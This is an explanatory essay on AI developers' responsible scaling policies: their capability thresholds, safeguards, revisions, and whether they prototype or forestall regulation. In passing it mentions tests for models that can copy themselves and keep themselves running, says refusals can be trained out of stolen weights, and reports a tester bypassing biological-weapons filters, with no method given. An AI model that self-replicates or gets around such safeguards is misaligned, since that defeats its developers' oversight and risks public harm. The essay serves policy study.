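# Responsible scaling policies as prototypes for AI regulation or as a way to forestall it

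## What a scaling policy is and how it relates to law

A scaling policy is a document in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous abilities it tests its models for, and which safeguards it must have in place before it trains or releases a model with those abilities. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. Other developers have since published similar documents under names such as "Preparedness Framework" or "Frontier Safety Framework".

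People who follow AI policy disagree about how scaling policies affect law. Advocates treat them as a draft of regulation, in which companies try out thresholds, tests and safeguards on themselves and legislators can later make the parts that work compulsory. Critics treat them as a way around regulation, because legislators who see companies policing themselves have less reason to act, and those who do act may simply copy what the companies wrote. Anthropic is a party to this dispute, as is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and did much of the early work on scaling policies.

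### A biological-weapons threshold, followed through

The standard definition comes from METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a September 2023 post published when the organisation was called ARC Evals. Such a policy specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and when it would have to stop deploying models or making them more capable until those measures improve. METR wanted a good policy to cover five things: the limits beyond which scaling up becomes unsafe, the protections needed to stay within them, the tests that give early warning, the response if protections lag behind (including a pause), and a way for outsiders to check that the company keeps its promises.

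METR used biological weapons as its illustration. Someone with enough expertise could probably build a dangerous weapon already, and the fear is that a language model would spread that expertise by guiding a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols. METR argued that if a model could do this, its developer would have to make sure that no user could get such help from it and that nobody could steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If the developer could not block the help, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it should secure the weights as well as it can and build no further models with that ability until its security is good enough. A promise to have safeguard Y in place if a model can do X is called an if-then commitment, and X is called a capability threshold.

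Anthropic (2023) had put this scheme into a company policy a week earlier, with METR's advice. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. A chess program or a language model from 2018 is at ASL-1 and needs no special measures. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model at that level may supply some weapons-related information that a search engine would miss, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. A model reaches ASL-3 when access to it would substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe beyond what search engines and textbooks already allow. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Early signs that a model can copy itself and keep itself running also put it at ASL-3.

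Teaching a model to refuse dangerous questions does not lower its AI Safety Level (ASL) under Anthropic's policy. Anyone who stole the weights could cheaply train the refusals away, so Anthropic counted a model as ASL-3 if extra work, at less than 1% of the original training cost, could give it the dangerous ability.

Anthropic promised to test every three months, and also each time "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that the same result would have taken without any improvement in training techniques. Anthropic aimed to set the tests' warning threshold a factor of six in effective compute below the danger point. If a model falls just short of that threshold in one test, it will still be short of the danger point at the next, after its effective compute has grown fourfold. The remaining factor of one and a half leaves room for training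 to continue while the testers work.

For biology, however, the 2023 policy contained no finished test. Anthropic still had to work with outside experts to decide who might attempt which attack and which new abilities would raise the risk too far, and then find a measurable warning sign of those abilities. It reported that a model similar to Claude 2 had come out below ASL-3 in earlier biological tests, and it conceded that experts disagreed at every layer of the problem. The biological threshold was a phrase about substantially increased risk, and the company had yet to settle what would count. The test for self-copying was much more definite. It had five sample tasks, a task counted as passed if the model managed it once in ten tries, and the model reached the warning threshold if it passed half of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined the biological threshold more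 precisely, as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain biological weapons and use them.

If a model triggers the policy's warning, Anthropic must have security good enough that criminal and terrorist groups are unlikely to steal the weights, and that states could do so only at significant expense, before it continues training. No one may use the model, including Anthropic's staff, until world-class specialists have spent many dozens of hours per subject trying to get catastrophic help from it and failed. Automated filters must screen for misuse, and the model's inputs and outputs must be kept for at least 30 days.

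Anthropic committed to pause training if the security is not ready, and to check whether the test result that triggered the pause was correct. If the test was overcautious, the company writes a better one, amends the policy and resumes training. If the model is close to the threshold, training stays paused until the security is in place. If the model has already passed the threshold, the company locks down the weights at once, and its senior people, including the chief executive, consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause.

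That is a serious commitment on paper, but it leaves a lot to the company's judgement when the company has the most to lose by stopping. The company that wants to go on training also decides whether the alarm was false. Still, companies have taken some precautions of the kind the "then" half requires. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological or chemical weapons. The releases alone don't show whether the written policies drove those decisions or whether the companies would have been careful anyway.

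### How the practice spread

Other companies followed quickly. *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), from the website The AI Downside, dates OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to 2023 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework to 2024. On 21 May 2024, at an AI safety summit hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by signing the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists signatories from outside the United States, including Mistral AI in France, G42 in the Emirates, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu in China. Four more companies joined later.

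Twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) still used that count in July 2026. All twelve were among the twenty signatories. Of the other eight, six had published nothing of the kind when METR compiled its list of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*; IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026 the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy nonprofit, still urged Mistral, Zhipu (by then called Z.ai), Alibaba and DeepSeek to publish a full framework.

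Counting all twelve documents as scaling policies is also generous, because by METR's tally only nine contain capability thresholds. The policies of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia have none, and so lack the "if" in the if-then commitment. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Whether the industry has already adopted scaling policies therefore depends on which parts of a policy one counts.

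### Who writes, changes and enforces the policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, calls the company's policy a set of protocols that it is "unilaterally adopting". Anthropic wrote the policy with advice from METR, and no regulator had to approve it. The company's board can change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. A member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, checks compliance and reports to the board and the Trust each quarter. From the start, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly scaling up AI, but only after consulting governments.

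A minor episode from the first year illustrates how self-enforcement works. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that its tests in one subject area had not been designed to establish the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic (2026) disclosed both lapses in its published record of changes and judged that they posed minimal risk. It then extended the testing interval to six months and said in the new policy that it could not yet confidently predict the margin.

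One can read this either way. The public knows about the lapses because the company admitted them, and a trial run is meant to correct rules that the company cannot carry out. But the company also judged how serious its own breach was and then relaxed the rule, without any outside say. It has since revised the policy several times, including a complete rewrite in February 2026.

Competition strains pledges to stop more than any other part of a policy, and METR anticipated this. Its 2023 post suggested an escape clause for a developer that believes its rivals' scaling is unacceptably dangerous. After exhausting other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation, the developer might in some scenarios keep scaling, provided it tells its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe. The changes companies later made to their policies were less demanding.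 Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their promises to pause unilaterally, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve policies and found the commitments so vague that readers could hardly predict a company's decisions from them or tell afterwards whether it had complied. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would score 54%, three times the median company's score.

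California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety document called a frontier AI framework, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). Anthropic meets the Californian requirement with its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can therefore have both a voluntary safety document and one required by law.

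### Three things critics call preemption

Critics often object that scaling policies "preempt" regulation. They use the word for three different events, and a good deal of confusion follows.

Forestalling happens when voluntary rules prevent or delay binding law. Within a month of METR's post, readers feared that people would take scaling policies for a good substitute for regulation. METR reworded the passage in October 2023 to state that it does not intend the policies as a substitute, now or in the future. The rewording settles what METR intended but not how ministers and legislators respond, and voluntary rules can forestall law without anyone intending it. *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (Computer Weekly, 2024) reports that the magazine asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, and officials answered that the agreements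 reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". Yet, according to Politico, three of the four developers that had promised at the previous summit to open their models for testing before release had still not given the government that access. The officials' reply is what forestalling would look like from the outside, though it hardly proves that Britain would have legislated that year without the commitments.

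Shaping means influencing the content of a law that does pass, including by weakening it. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Companies lobbied long before they had scaling policies, but a published policy gives them a ready text to offer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by a Washington think tank, found that the most demanding bills failed and that more modest ones mirroring industry practice became law. One would expect this pattern if companies had set the terms, but also if legislators had sensibly preferred rules that somebody had already tried.

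Lawyers call it preemption when federal law displaces state law. CSIS describes the US government's stated aim as a federal framework that can replace the patchwork of state rules and reduce the burden on companies. Congress could pass such a law even if no company had ever written a scaling policy.

An argument that scaling policies forestall regulation does not show that they shape it, or that federal law overrides state law, because each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Whether the policies forestalled a law depends on a judgement about what legislators would otherwise have done. Evidence of shaping can be found in successive drafts of a law and in what companies asked for. Federal override can be checked in the text of a statute or bill. The passage of SB 53 counts against the idea that scaling policies forestalled all regulation in California, but not against the claim that companies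 shaped it, since a law can pass and still reflect what companies wanted.

Companies' positions are also hard to classify. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and has long advocated a federal framework. The endorsement is some evidence that the company was not trying to prevent all AI law in California. It is much weaker evidence that the company was not trying to shape the law, since Anthropic praised it for leaving developers flexibility in how they implement their safety measures. Supporting federal rules also does not necessarily mean wanting to override state ones, since Congress could set a national minimum and let states go further.

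The three can also occur together. Shaping could lead to forestalling if a weak state law satisfied legislators who would otherwise have sought a stronger one later. Congress might then enact a standard taken from the companies' policies and bar states from exceeding it. A claim that this whole sequence occurred requires separate evidence for each step.

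## The claim that scaling policies are prototypes for regulation

Advocates claim that scaling policies test mechanisms that law can then adopt, and that they make such law more likely or better than it would otherwise have been. The steps in this prototype claim can also fail separately. In September 2023, METR called the policies a "testbed" and hoped they would lead to rules requiring developers to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and to restrict a system when nothing else would contain the risk. Such rules could take the form of industry standards, outside audits, national laws or treaties.

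In METR's sketch of how this would happen, more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within months. Outsiders would compare and criticise the policies while the developers worked out the practical details by following them. Regulators could then draw on practices that several companies had tested, and hire the people who had run them. METR thought outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers had set for themselves, so it did not expect the law to copy the policies.

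### Where the argument comes from

Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind scaling policies, made the fullest early case for this claim in October 2023. He argued that legislators can see from a published policy what companies already do, which helps them design and justify a rule. A published policy also gives critics a definite text to attack and makes the idea that AI development may need serious precautions more respectable. Christiano did not think voluntary policies were enough, because some companies would never adopt one, nobody would oversee them properly, and the public ought to demand more safety than developers would volunteer.

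Christiano said he would have significant reservations about scaling policies if he believed they made regulation harder. He admitted that he was not a policy expert. He also said he had mostly seen people propose scaling policies where the likely alternative was less action. The argument depends heavily on this observation, because a voluntary policy looks much worse if the alternative was a law.

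The word "prototype" comes from Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, which describes scaling policies as "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but as a prototype for it." Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months and named three elements of a good law:

- **Transparency.** Companies would have to publish a scaling policy and the results of risk tests on each new generation of models, and there would be some way to check that what they published was true.
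- **Incentives for better practices.** Anthropic conceded that a company could satisfy a transparency rule by declaring very weak safeguards. A regulator might therefore list the dangers that every policy must address, set the standards itself, or hold companies to account when they fell obviously below the best practice of their peers. Anthropic was unsure which of these would work best.
- **Simplicity and focus.** The law should impose no burdens unrelated to catastrophic risk.

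It preferred a federal law, which could also displace state rules, with state laws as a backstop if Congress was too slow.

Holden Karnofsky has a stake in how people judge scaling policies because he worked with METR on the original idea, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives the policies three goals: to press companies to get their safeguards ready, to test practices that could feed into law, and to build wider agreement about the risks. He did not count a voluntary pause in AI development among the core goals. Testing practices this way never required ironclad promises, he argued, because a safeguard that most companies use, or publicly support, is easier to make compulsory. He hoped legislators would treat voluntary practice as a floor if political will turned out strong, and thought it might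 be the best anyone would get if political will turned out weak.

The argument as a whole needs four things to be true:

1. Companies that adopt safeguards voluntarily find out which ones are feasible.
2. In doing so they build up the tests, staff and records that a regulator will need.
3. Legislators more readily require what companies already do.
4. The resulting law goes at least as far as the voluntary practice.

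In February 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the "theory of change" behind its scaling policy, meaning how it expected the policy to affect the company, its competitors and governments. Anthropic reported that the policy had succeeded in putting pressure on the company itself and in getting other companies to imitate it, but had failed to build a consensus about risk or to get the US federal government to act.

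### Safeguards that work, thresholds that blur

The best evidence on feasibility comes from the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic activated for relevant models in May 2025. They include automated filters that block help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says that it did this at reasonable cost and that some other companies have since adopted similar filters for biology. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have done it without something very like the scaling policy. Strong filters require cooperation from engineers, staff who handle customer complaints and partners who offer the models on other platforms, all of whom have other priorities. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

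This is decent evidence that a company can run such filters and stay in business, but it is less clear how well they stop a determined attacker. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, one tester described finding a general way around the biological filters in about 40 person-hours, then reporting the flaw and getting it patched.

The security half of ASL-3 is a less clear success. In the month the safeguards came into force, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and Karnofsky has since written that protecting the model weights from skilled staff with authorised access was unrealistic in the time available. Legislators who hear that ASL-3 proved feasible should also know about this change.

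The trial has so far produced mostly negative results for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's earlier policy pointed towards protecting model weights against state-backed hackers once models became dangerous enough. Anthropic now cites a report in which RAND, a research institute, calls the highest grade of such security "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky saw no way to reach the required protection within about two years without pausing development, perhaps for years, or releasing models only in very limited settings.

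Voluntary trials of safeguards are biased in a way their advocates rarely spell out. A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals. If a law makes every company pause, each loses much less ground, at least to competitors under the same law. So a safeguard can be impractical for one volunteer but manageable for a whole industry, and a voluntary trial can't show whether this is the case. Such trials will tend to favor safeguards that put a company at little competitive disadvantage and make the others look impractical.

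An if-then commitment also needs a condition that somebody can check. METR warned in 2023 that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new, and that nobody could be sure of finding measures that gave reliable early warning without constant false alarms. Anthropic ran into this problem, which it calls a "zone of ambiguity", when its models came close to thresholds in its policy and it could not tell whether they had crossed them.

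Biology is its main example. Anthropic's models know enough biology to pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either, since a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice produce a weapon. Anthropic looked for better evidence, including by supporting an extensive trial in a working laboratory. The results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish. More than nine months after the company activated ASL-3, Karnofsky reported that it still had no compelling evidence of high risk.

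The policy's threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research caused similar trouble. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of it, but admitted that ruling out this capability was getting harder and rested on more subjective judgements than it would like. It then rewrote the threshold in terms of doubling the pace of progress, and in April had to explain that it meant the pace at which AI capabilities improve, not the productivity of researchers. In May it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. By July Anthropic was on version 3.4 of the policy, the fifth version in under five months. Frequent revision may suit a prototype, but it suggests that a legislator who had copied any one of these definitions into a statute would soon have wanted to change it.

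This weakens the premise about feasibility. Anthropic's experience shows that the safeguards in an if-then commitment can work, up to a point, but it leaves unsettled how to tell when they are required. Anthropic doubted its own test results and was free to act out of caution, but a regulator who wants to force a reluctant company to do the same needs grounds that will survive a challenge. Anthropic concedes that its internal uncertainty makes a weak case for action across the industry.

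How much damage this does depends on who carries the burden of proof. A law that requires safeguards only once somebody has shown that a model is dangerous does nothing in the zone of ambiguity. If the law instead requires safeguards until the developer has shown that the risk is low, ambiguity is enough to trigger them, which is roughly how Anthropic treated itself. Karnofsky favours this second kind of regime, inspired by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which developers must argue that their systems are safe enough. He also thinks he may have overestimated how willing policymakers were to assume danger until someone proves safety. If so, the obstacle to an if-then law is at least as much political as scientific.

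### Tests, staff and records inside the company

Scaling policies have built up expertise in companies. Anthropic said in 2024 that its security team, its misuse team and the team that tests models for dangerous abilities all had to hire faster to meet the requirements of its scaling policy. Work done for the policy also provided much of what the company needed to keep other promises, such as those it made to the White House and at the Bletchley Park AI summit.

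The records may be more useful to a future regulator. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed it met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that writing the whole case down in one place exposed its weakest parts. Afterwards, colleagues who wanted to loosen a filter often said they would have to explain the change in the next update. A regulator could demand such a report from every large developer without settling any scientific disputes about thresholds.

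But the expertise is inside the companies, and METR hoped regulators would draw on it. Anthropic's 2026 assessment does not report that any regulator has hired the company's testers or taken over its tests. Also, the more a threshold would restrict a company, the less a regulator can trust the company's own finding that it has not been reached. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause unilaterally. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track, though he does not believe the company made unreasonable calls.

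Independent reviewers would be the obvious remedy, but scaling policies have done much less to create those. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic found them hard to recruit because many of its staff have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best able to do the work. Government agencies, he adds, are unlikely to want to pass public judgement on a single company. Williams and Freund, two researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, reply in their 2026 commentary *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic could help create such reviewers, for instance by committing to work with them. Until then, they write, the company is in effect grading its own homework. The trial has at least shown legislators the shortage of independent reviewers, which is useful to know when drafting an audit requirement.

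### Why legislators like what companies already do

The premise about legislators has the most support of the four. Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic says, more cautiously, that the principles behind the policies helped inform those rules. Karnofsky observes that a requirement to have something like a scaling policy is a substantial part of the most promising regulation that has passed or come close to passing. He concluded from policy discussions that participants care enormously about which safety practices are feasible without slowing the industry. In 2023, Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic and helped draft its first policy, made an older version of the argument. He said that governments are good at dealing with a minority of companies that charge ahead after most of the industry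 has committed to a standard.

But if legislators mainly ask whether anyone already does a thing, they will require companies to publish a policy and leave out the safeguards that companies have only promised for later. Karnofsky concedes that, as of February 2026, he did not think any law had come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards, or a pause in set circumstances. He used to think that an ambitious safety regime might become more likely if companies agreed it was desirable. He now puts more weight on companies adopting more and more measures that reduce risk without slowing them down, which the law can then make compulsory over time. This claim is considerably more modest than METR's in 2023, but more believable.

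A reader of Karnofsky's post objected that he had conceded too much. The EU Code of Practice allows a developer to proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, and laws in California and New York require developers to follow their own frameworks. Whether these rules create a legal duty to stop depends on who decides what counts as acceptable and whether a developer can avoid the duty by rewriting its framework.

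Hubinger drew a bleaker conclusion than Karnofsky. In the comments under the same post, he wrote that the case for scaling policies had always depended heavily on their turning into regulation, that this was now "extremely unlikely", and that Anthropic's new policy relied on transparency instead. Anthropic lists the laws in California and New York among the policy's successes, but Hubinger had much stronger regulation in mind. His 2023 scenario ended with governments barring companies from building more powerful models until they could show that they understood the ones they had. A law that requires companies to publish a safety framework is little progress toward that.

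The federal government also did not act within the eighteen months Anthropic had asked for. Sixteen months in, Anthropic reported that federal policy had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth and that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction. Anthropic had hoped that models crossing thresholds would prompt governments to act, but it now regards government engagement as a long-term project that capability gains alone will not bring about. Karnofsky points out that companies adopted the first policies when the prospects for aggressive regulation were near their peak. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had recently begun speaking out about catastrophic risks, and a British summit and a US executive order were on the way. Anyone extrapolating from 2023 would have expected a very different 2026. If the change in political climate explains the weak federal response, that response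 is poor evidence that scaling policies did harm. It is equally fair to say that the policies made little difference against such a strong political shift.

### A floor under the law

The premise that law will go at least as far as voluntary practice is the hardest to test. Karnofsky originally hoped that a strong law would start from what companies were doing, and that without one, their practices would be the best available. Almost any result fits one of these two outcomes. The premise is testable only if it is narrowed to the claim that any law that passes will require at least what the leading companies were already doing.

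Anthropic says its new safety roadmap, a list of public but non-binding goals, gives the public much more detail than existing legislation requires. The successes it claims in law mainly concern transparency. In 2024, however, it argued that transparency alone would not produce good policies and that regulation should push companies to write better ones.

Proposals for legislation have also influenced scaling policies, the reverse of what the prototype claim describes. Anthropic says it borrowed non-binding public targets partly from the transparency approach it had been advocating for legislation. So when it dropped the pledge to pause from its policy in 2026, it brought its voluntary rules closer to the kind of law it had asked for.

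Williams and Freund accept much of Anthropic's reasoning for the change, including the argument that it cannot bear the cost of strong safeguards alone. But they think this reasoning commits the company to pushing harder for regulation than it has, even allowing for the political climate. Karnofsky writes that regulators might conclude from the retreat that companies' statements about safety are not credible enough to base a law on, or that even a willing company cannot keep the risks low without help from the law. He thinks both conclusions are mostly true. If legislators draw the second, the policy's failure as a prototype could help the case for regulation more than its success would have.

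### What to expect if the claim is right

Codification, the taking over of a voluntary practice into binding law, comes in degrees. A law can require a developer to

- publish a safety policy,
- follow it,
- cover set topics in it,
- meet a minimum that somebody outside the company has set,
- let outsiders check, and
- stop if the required safeguards are missing.

If the prototype claim is right, a law should contain each of these steps that companies had already taken, in the same form or a stronger one. The duty to stop is the best test of the claim, because most of the published policies set conditions for halting deployment or development. A law that requires only publication adopts the part that demanded least of the companies. The legal duty should also hold when a company weakens its policy, because otherwise the law sets no minimum. Regulators should be making some use of the tests,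 staff and records that companies have built up.

Companies' lobbying is better evidence of whether their scaling policies are prototypes for regulation than a law's resemblance to those policies. The resemblance between state bills and industry practice, for example, can't settle the question. A developer that already uses a safeguard should want the law to impose it on competitors, who would then bear the same burden. If it lobbies to keep that safeguard out of the bill, either its voluntary practice was weaker than advertised or it values its freedom to abandon the safeguard.

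The hardest part of the claim to check is whether scaling policies made law more likely or better. A strict law might have passed anyway, and a weak law might still be better than what would have passed without the policies. Evidence has to come from comparisons with bills that did not build on scaling policies, with places that set out to regulate before companies had written any, and with what legislators might have done if advocates had spent their political effort on something else.

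## How voluntary rules can forestall regulation

Within weeks, critics predicted the opposite of what METR and Christiano had, saying that scaling policies would make strong laws less likely because officials would relax or copy a weak standard. Economists had made a formal version of this argument more than twenty years earlier, about companies that cut pollution to keep governments from regulating them.

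### The critics of 2023

The most detailed criticism was Simeon Campos's *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), published under the name simeon_c about five weeks after Anthropic's policy came out. Campos had studied safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power, for some months and had worked with the bodies that write AI standards. He argued that companies in those industries first decide how much risk is acceptable, stating how likely and how severe a harm may be. They then list the threats, estimate each one and keep changing the design until the estimates fall below the limit. American nuclear regulators, for example, require reactor designs to have a theoretical core damage rate of no more than once in 10,000 years.

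Scaling policies attach safeguards to named capabilities without deciding how much risk is acceptable or estimating how much remains. Anthropic's policy called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive by itself in the outside world, and Campos asked whether that meant one in ten or one in a thousand. METR's example of a biological threshold was a model that could make most people with a life sciences degree about as effective at developing weapons as specialists with PhDs. Campos thought that without a stated limit on the risk, nobody could say whether it would be acceptable for a model to do this for only a tenth of them.

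Campos expected companies to push for a weak version of scaling policies by arguing that pausing was unrealistic and bad for innovation. He thought officials would struggle to tell the weak version from a strong one, because the difference lies in details and the policies don't quantify risk. Officials would probably accept the weak version because it seems to offer safety without slowing progress. Dangerous models would then arrive before anyone had time to tighten the rules. Campos would have welcomed a law based on an extremely ambitious scaling policy, but he did not expect companies to adopt such a policy without government intervention.

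Campos's complaint about vagueness has held up well. *Responsible Scaling*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared Anthropic's policy with the British government's guidance on such policies. Its top recommendation was that AI companies define risk thresholds that others can verify. The 2025 assessment of twelve policies also found their commitments too vague for readers to predict what a company would do. Still, Campos may have underrated officials a little, because the British guidance shows that at least one government had its own standard for judging the companies' policies.

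Campos's estimate of the danger has much weaker support. He informally asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew how likely an ASL-3 model was to cause human extinction in a given year, and reported answers above 1% and as high as 5%. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards only in May 2025, far too recently for experience to confirm or refute such a figure.

A commenter under Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* went further and accused the policies of supporting regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Anthropic's policy dealt with disasters that a model causes directly, so the company could keep scaling as long as its own staff and trustees didn't consider that risk too high. The commenter thought that companies had ignored established risk management in favour of their own framework, and that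 lobbying governments to enforce it would make things worse, because policymakers would have a false sense of safety and neglect harms that AI was already causing.

False reassurance forestalls regulation, whereas regulatory capture is an extreme form of shaping it. No law was based on scaling policies in October 2023, so the commenter's claim about capture could only be a prediction.

Akash Wasil was more careful about motives. He mentioned a suspicion that scaling policies were a deliberate attempt to dilute the policy debate, but said he was not yet convinced of it. In a 2023 article for OMFIF, a think tank on finance and central banking, he said the policies put into writing a belief that companies should be allowed to go on racing if they promise to run tests. He added that the companies were not advocating measures that would substantially slow the race, and that some evidence suggested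 they were opposing meaningful regulation. His criticism does not depend on the companies' motives, since people who mean well can also give officials false reassurance.

Several critics also objected to the name. Campos thought that "responsible scaling" rules out the option of not scaling. He proposed "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead, with a notice in each policy that governments should not adopt it as public policy. A participant in the discussion of Christiano's post did not mind "responsible" but wanted to replace "scaling" with "training and deployment", because developers demonstrably can do those responsibly. Jack Stilgoe, an academic who writes about science and policy, mocked the idea in *Figuring on Biggering*, which opens with the factory owner in Dr. Seuss's *The Lorax* who only wanted to grow bigger. Christiano conceded that the name might be wrong, and that it would be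 bad if it gave people a false sense of security.

The name has mattered less than they feared, since neither OpenAI and Google DeepMind nor California's legislators adopted it.

Control AI, a group critical of scaling policies, formed in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, according to its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*. The group argued that scaling policies would leave companies free to make their models more powerful "without limits or guardrails". That overstates the case, since Anthropic's policy did contain limits, though the company could rewrite them. Control AI takes credit for keeping an endorsement of scaling policies out of the summit's communiqué and for the prime minister's refusal to use the term when asked.

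The group's own list of achievements doesn't show whether the communiqué would have read differently without the group. Even if the group did influence it, the victory was small, because the same government had issued guidance on "responsible capability scaling" in time for the summit and, seven months later in Seoul, collected companies' signatures on a promise to publish safety frameworks.

### Whether there is a second chance

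A defender of scaling policies replied under Campos's post that almost all of it was irrelevant, because everybody already agreed that the existing policies were insufficient. The defender thought the important question was whether writing them into law would make better law easier or harder to pass later, which Campos had discussed in only one short paragraph. To the defender, Campos's pessimism seemed to rest on a belief that AI would advance too fast for legislators ever to revise their first attempt. The defender expected opportunities for legislation to keep arising as AI grew in economic importance.

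A central disagreement is whether political attention comes only once. If it does, a weak rule uses it up. A commenter under Christiano's post called this the "resource mindset" and rejected it, arguing that small useful steps in policy lead to larger ones. It would also be quite hard to write a scaling policy that blocks future regulation, because a company's document cannot bind a sovereign government. Once a regulator exists, legislators can easily give it more to do and rarely abolish it. New leaders like to pass their own laws and care much less about repealing old ones.

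These are decent reasons to expect a weak law to grow into a stronger one, but much weaker reasons to expect a voluntary policy to grow into a law, because a voluntary policy creates no regulator that could be given more tasks. The defender's argument applies only after a law has passed. Campos and the others were worried about the stage before that, when officials look at what companies are already doing and decide whether to regulate.

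### A model of when the public demands a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how companies can forestall regulation through voluntary action. It adapts the economics of market entry, in which an established company keeps out a competitor by making investments that leave the competitor too little to gain. In the model, the public is the potential entrant, and it might enter politics. A company makes people better off so that they have less reason to fight for a law. This differs from deterring a commercial rival, where the company would try to make entry more painful.

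In a simplified form the model has three steps:

1. Companies decide how far to restrain themselves, knowing that the public might later demand regulation.
2. The public looks at the voluntary rules and decides whether to campaign. Campaigning is costly, because people have to inform themselves, organise and lobby.
3. If the public campaigns, it gets a law. If it doesn't, the voluntary rules stay in place.

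Let L be what the law is worth to the public, V what the voluntary rules are worth, and C the cost of the campaign. (Real campaigns often fail, but supposing that they always succeed makes the logic easier to see.) The public ends up with L − C if it campaigns and with V if it does not. So it campaigns only if

L − V > C,

that is, if the law's advantage over the voluntary rules exceeds the cost of getting it.

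Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law is worth 100 to the public and campaigning for it costs 40. Without voluntary rules, the public campaigns and gains 60. If companies adopt voluntary rules worth 65, the law would add only 35, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the public doesn't campaign and no law passes. This is the critics' claim. Now suppose the voluntary rules also give legislators a tested template, so that they need less expertise, fewer hearings and less persuasion, and the campaign's cost falls to 25. The law would still add 35, so the public campaigns and the law passes. This is the prototype claim, and it follows from the same inequality as the critics' claim.

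| Invented case | Law (L) | Voluntary rules (V) | Campaign (C) | Law adds (L − V) | Outcome | Public ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No voluntary rules | 100 | 0 | 40 | 100 | Law | 60 |
| Voluntary rules | 100 | 65 | 40 | 35 | No law | 65 |
| Voluntary rules, tested template | 100 | 65 | 25 | 35 | Law | 75 |
| Voluntary rules, template weakens the law | 80 | 65 | 25 | 15 | No law | 65 |

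Advocates and critics can therefore agree on the theory but disagree about the sizes of the effects. Scaling policies raise V, which makes a law less likely, and may lower C, which makes one more likely. They may also change L. If legislators copy a weak template, the law is worth less, and in the last row it is no longer worth campaigning for, even with the lower C. Campos's worry about a weak benchmark concerns this effect on L. If the copied law were worth 95, it would pass and leave the public with 70, which is still better than the voluntary rules alone.

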